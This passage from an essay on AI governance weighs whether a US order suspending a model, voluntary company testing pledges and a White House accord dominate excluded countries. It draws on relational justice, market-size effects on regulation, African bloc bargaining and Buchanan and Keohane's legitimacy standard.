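In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) apply a similar idea to AI in general. They draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who saw domination and oppression as the main forms of injustice. They conclude that a group should have democratic control over an AI system to the extent that the system shapes what the group's members do.

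Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't lead participants to see its decisions as fairer, but letting them try other divisions and discuss them did, although 80% of the groups kept the algorithm's division. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may just have discovered that the algorithm's answer was good. The experiment is also about what people find fair, which may differ from what others owe them.

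The charge of domination requires that someone depends on the supplier, can't easily replace it and has no influence over its decisions. One objection is that this makes domination far too common, since any shop can stop serving a customer, but a baker doesn't dominate people who can walk to another bakery.

There was little dependence of this kind in June 2026. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and its users could go back to older models or switch to another company's. Abdillahi concedes that few institutions had come to rely on either suspended model. The order is therefore good evidence that the United States can cut off foreigners, but weak evidence that it already dominates many of them. The same order would do much more damage to a network of clinics that had used one model for three years and retrained its nurses to use it.

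Taking part in the testing programme would do little to protect a country from being cut off. The British institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before release, but Anthropic doesn't mention any British role in the decision to suspend the model in its account. Countries that fear being cut off need advance notice, published criteria and a way to appeal, or else a second supplier.

Anthropic made a similar complaint on its own behalf. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A foreign hospital that relied on the model would have at least as much reason to want such a process.

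### The power to refuse and the size of the market

The argument from voluntariness also relies on the ability of excluded states to protect themselves at home. They all have the legal power to do so, but how useful that power is in practice depends heavily on how much a company would lose by leaving their markets.

In a hypothetical case, a developer earns $10 billion a year in the European Union and $2 million in Malawi, and both jurisdictions pass the same law requiring tests that cost the developer $20 million a year. The developer complies in the EU, where the tests cost 0.2% of its revenue, but leaves Malawi, where they cost ten times its revenue. Malawi's law is as valid as the EU's, but its main effect is that Malawians, including clinics, lose the product.

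A demand that costs the developer less could still work. Malawi might require the developer to hand over results it already has, or to let a local university run a test in Chichewa at the university's expense. Refusing a product also makes sense if the product is dangerous enough or easy to replace. But a country that needs the product can't get much by threatening to ban it.

The European Union's large market allows it to regulate developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Act has imposed duties on them since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever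 is higher, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

The Commission doesn't need a developer's invitation to use these powers, so it has much less reason than Malawi to want a seat in an American programme. The defender's point about regulation at home is largely correct for Europe.

The EU AI Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so it doesn't give the Commission a general right to examine every unreleased model in California. The Commission can block a product from that market, but it can't force anyone to supply one. Its new powers would therefore not have restored ENISA's access even if the American order had come in September instead of June.

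The EU also relies on private bodies. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* criticises the Act for leaving European standards organisations to turn its principles into technical requirements. Over half the members of the joint committee responsible represent corporate interests, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei. The organisations' standards will serve as benchmarks for complying with a public law, so an arrangement described as private can still involve public power.

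Abdillahi draws a lesson for Africa from the 1990s, when the United States classified strong encryption as a munition. American companies either sold foreigners deliberately weakened products or left foreign markets. She says the controls ended because open-source alternatives made them hard to enforce, European countries acted together, and companies wanted the sales. The EU secured freer access for its own members first, and African states benefited later without shaping the result.

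Abdillahi wants African governments to negotiate as a bloc through the African Union or regional bodies. Her other options all have serious drawbacks. Data centres in Africa would still be subject to American export law, which generally applies to the technology and the company wherever the machines are. Buying from China would replace one foreign dependence with another, and building African computing power could take five to ten years. Negotiating as a bloc is slow too, but she thinks it is the only option that could affect decisions being made now.

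A bloc might succeed where a single country fails. In the invented example, if the developer earned an average of $2 million in each of 54 African countries, it would earn $108 million in total, so a single $20 million testing requirement for the whole continent would be worth meeting. This works only if the governments agree on one set of tests, because the developer would leave every country if each imposed its own requirement.

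### The September pledges and the White House accord

In September 2026 the companies made new voluntary promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

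Embedding evaluators could make private testing much better, since people who work inside a company can see more than visitors who get a finished model for a few weeks. But the pledge gives excluded states no role and lets each company decide whom to let in.

That freedom could also help excluded states, since companies could invite evaluators from Nairobi or São Paulo. But anyone who supported the White House's September request to put American testers ahead of the British can't also use the argument from voluntariness. If testing agreements are a private matter between a company and an agency, it is hard to see why a government outside the agreement should tell the company which agencies to deal with.

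On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

Formally, the accord fits the argument from voluntariness well, because six companies have promised to behave responsibly and nobody has given an order to a foreign country. But the companies made their promise to a president whose administration had taken one signatory's new models off the market less than four months earlier. The accord also has no legal force, so a patient in Malawi who suffered because a company broke it could only complain, whereas a law would give people something to cite in court.

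### Standards of legitimacy for global institutions

If governments come to control who may use frontier models, people will need a standard for judging that control. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed one for global institutions such as the World Trade Organization. These institutions make rules for states and attach consequences to breaking them, although no world electorate chooses their leaders.

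Buchanan and Keohane think that the consent of states is not enough to make a global institution legitimate, because many governments don't represent their people. They also think it unrealistic to demand that such institutions be fully democratic. Under their intermediate standard, an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must not violate basic human rights, must do more good than feasible alternatives would, and must keep to its own procedures and stated goals. It must also give outsiders enough information to check whether it meets these conditions, and let them dispute its aims.

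This standard doesn't cover a testing institute that only measures models, because such an institute doesn't make rules for other states. That supports the argument from voluntariness. But if the United States permanently made foreign access depend on passing its tests, other countries would be subject to an American rule with serious consequences, and the standard would reasonably apply.

The June order would do badly by that standard, because no other democracy had consented to it and even the company it bound didn't get a written explanation. In its defence, some control over dangerous models may be better than none, and an emergency measure can't fairly be expected to have the procedures of a trade organisation, as a standing system of licences could.

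According to Wielinga and Buijsman, the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal hold that AI governance isn't legitimate without a minimum of democracy. In a 2022 article, Erman and Furendal argue that technology companies can make global AI governance more transparent and accountable but lack the right kind of authority to make it democratic.

Buchanan and Keohane could count embedded evaluators as real progress if the evaluators published enough for outsiders to check a company's claims. On Erman and Furendal's view, a company that picks its own evaluators may become more open, but the people affected still haven't authorised anybody to act for them.

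Buchanan and Keohane's standard is more practical for an American system of foreign access. The United States could publish its criteria, hear objections and seek the agreement of other democracies within a few years, without first creating a global parliament. But as Buchanan and Keohane recognise, strong states can make refusal so damaging for weak ones that consent is hardly voluntary. A small democracy whose clinics would lose their software if it refused would probably accept whatever terms the United States offered.
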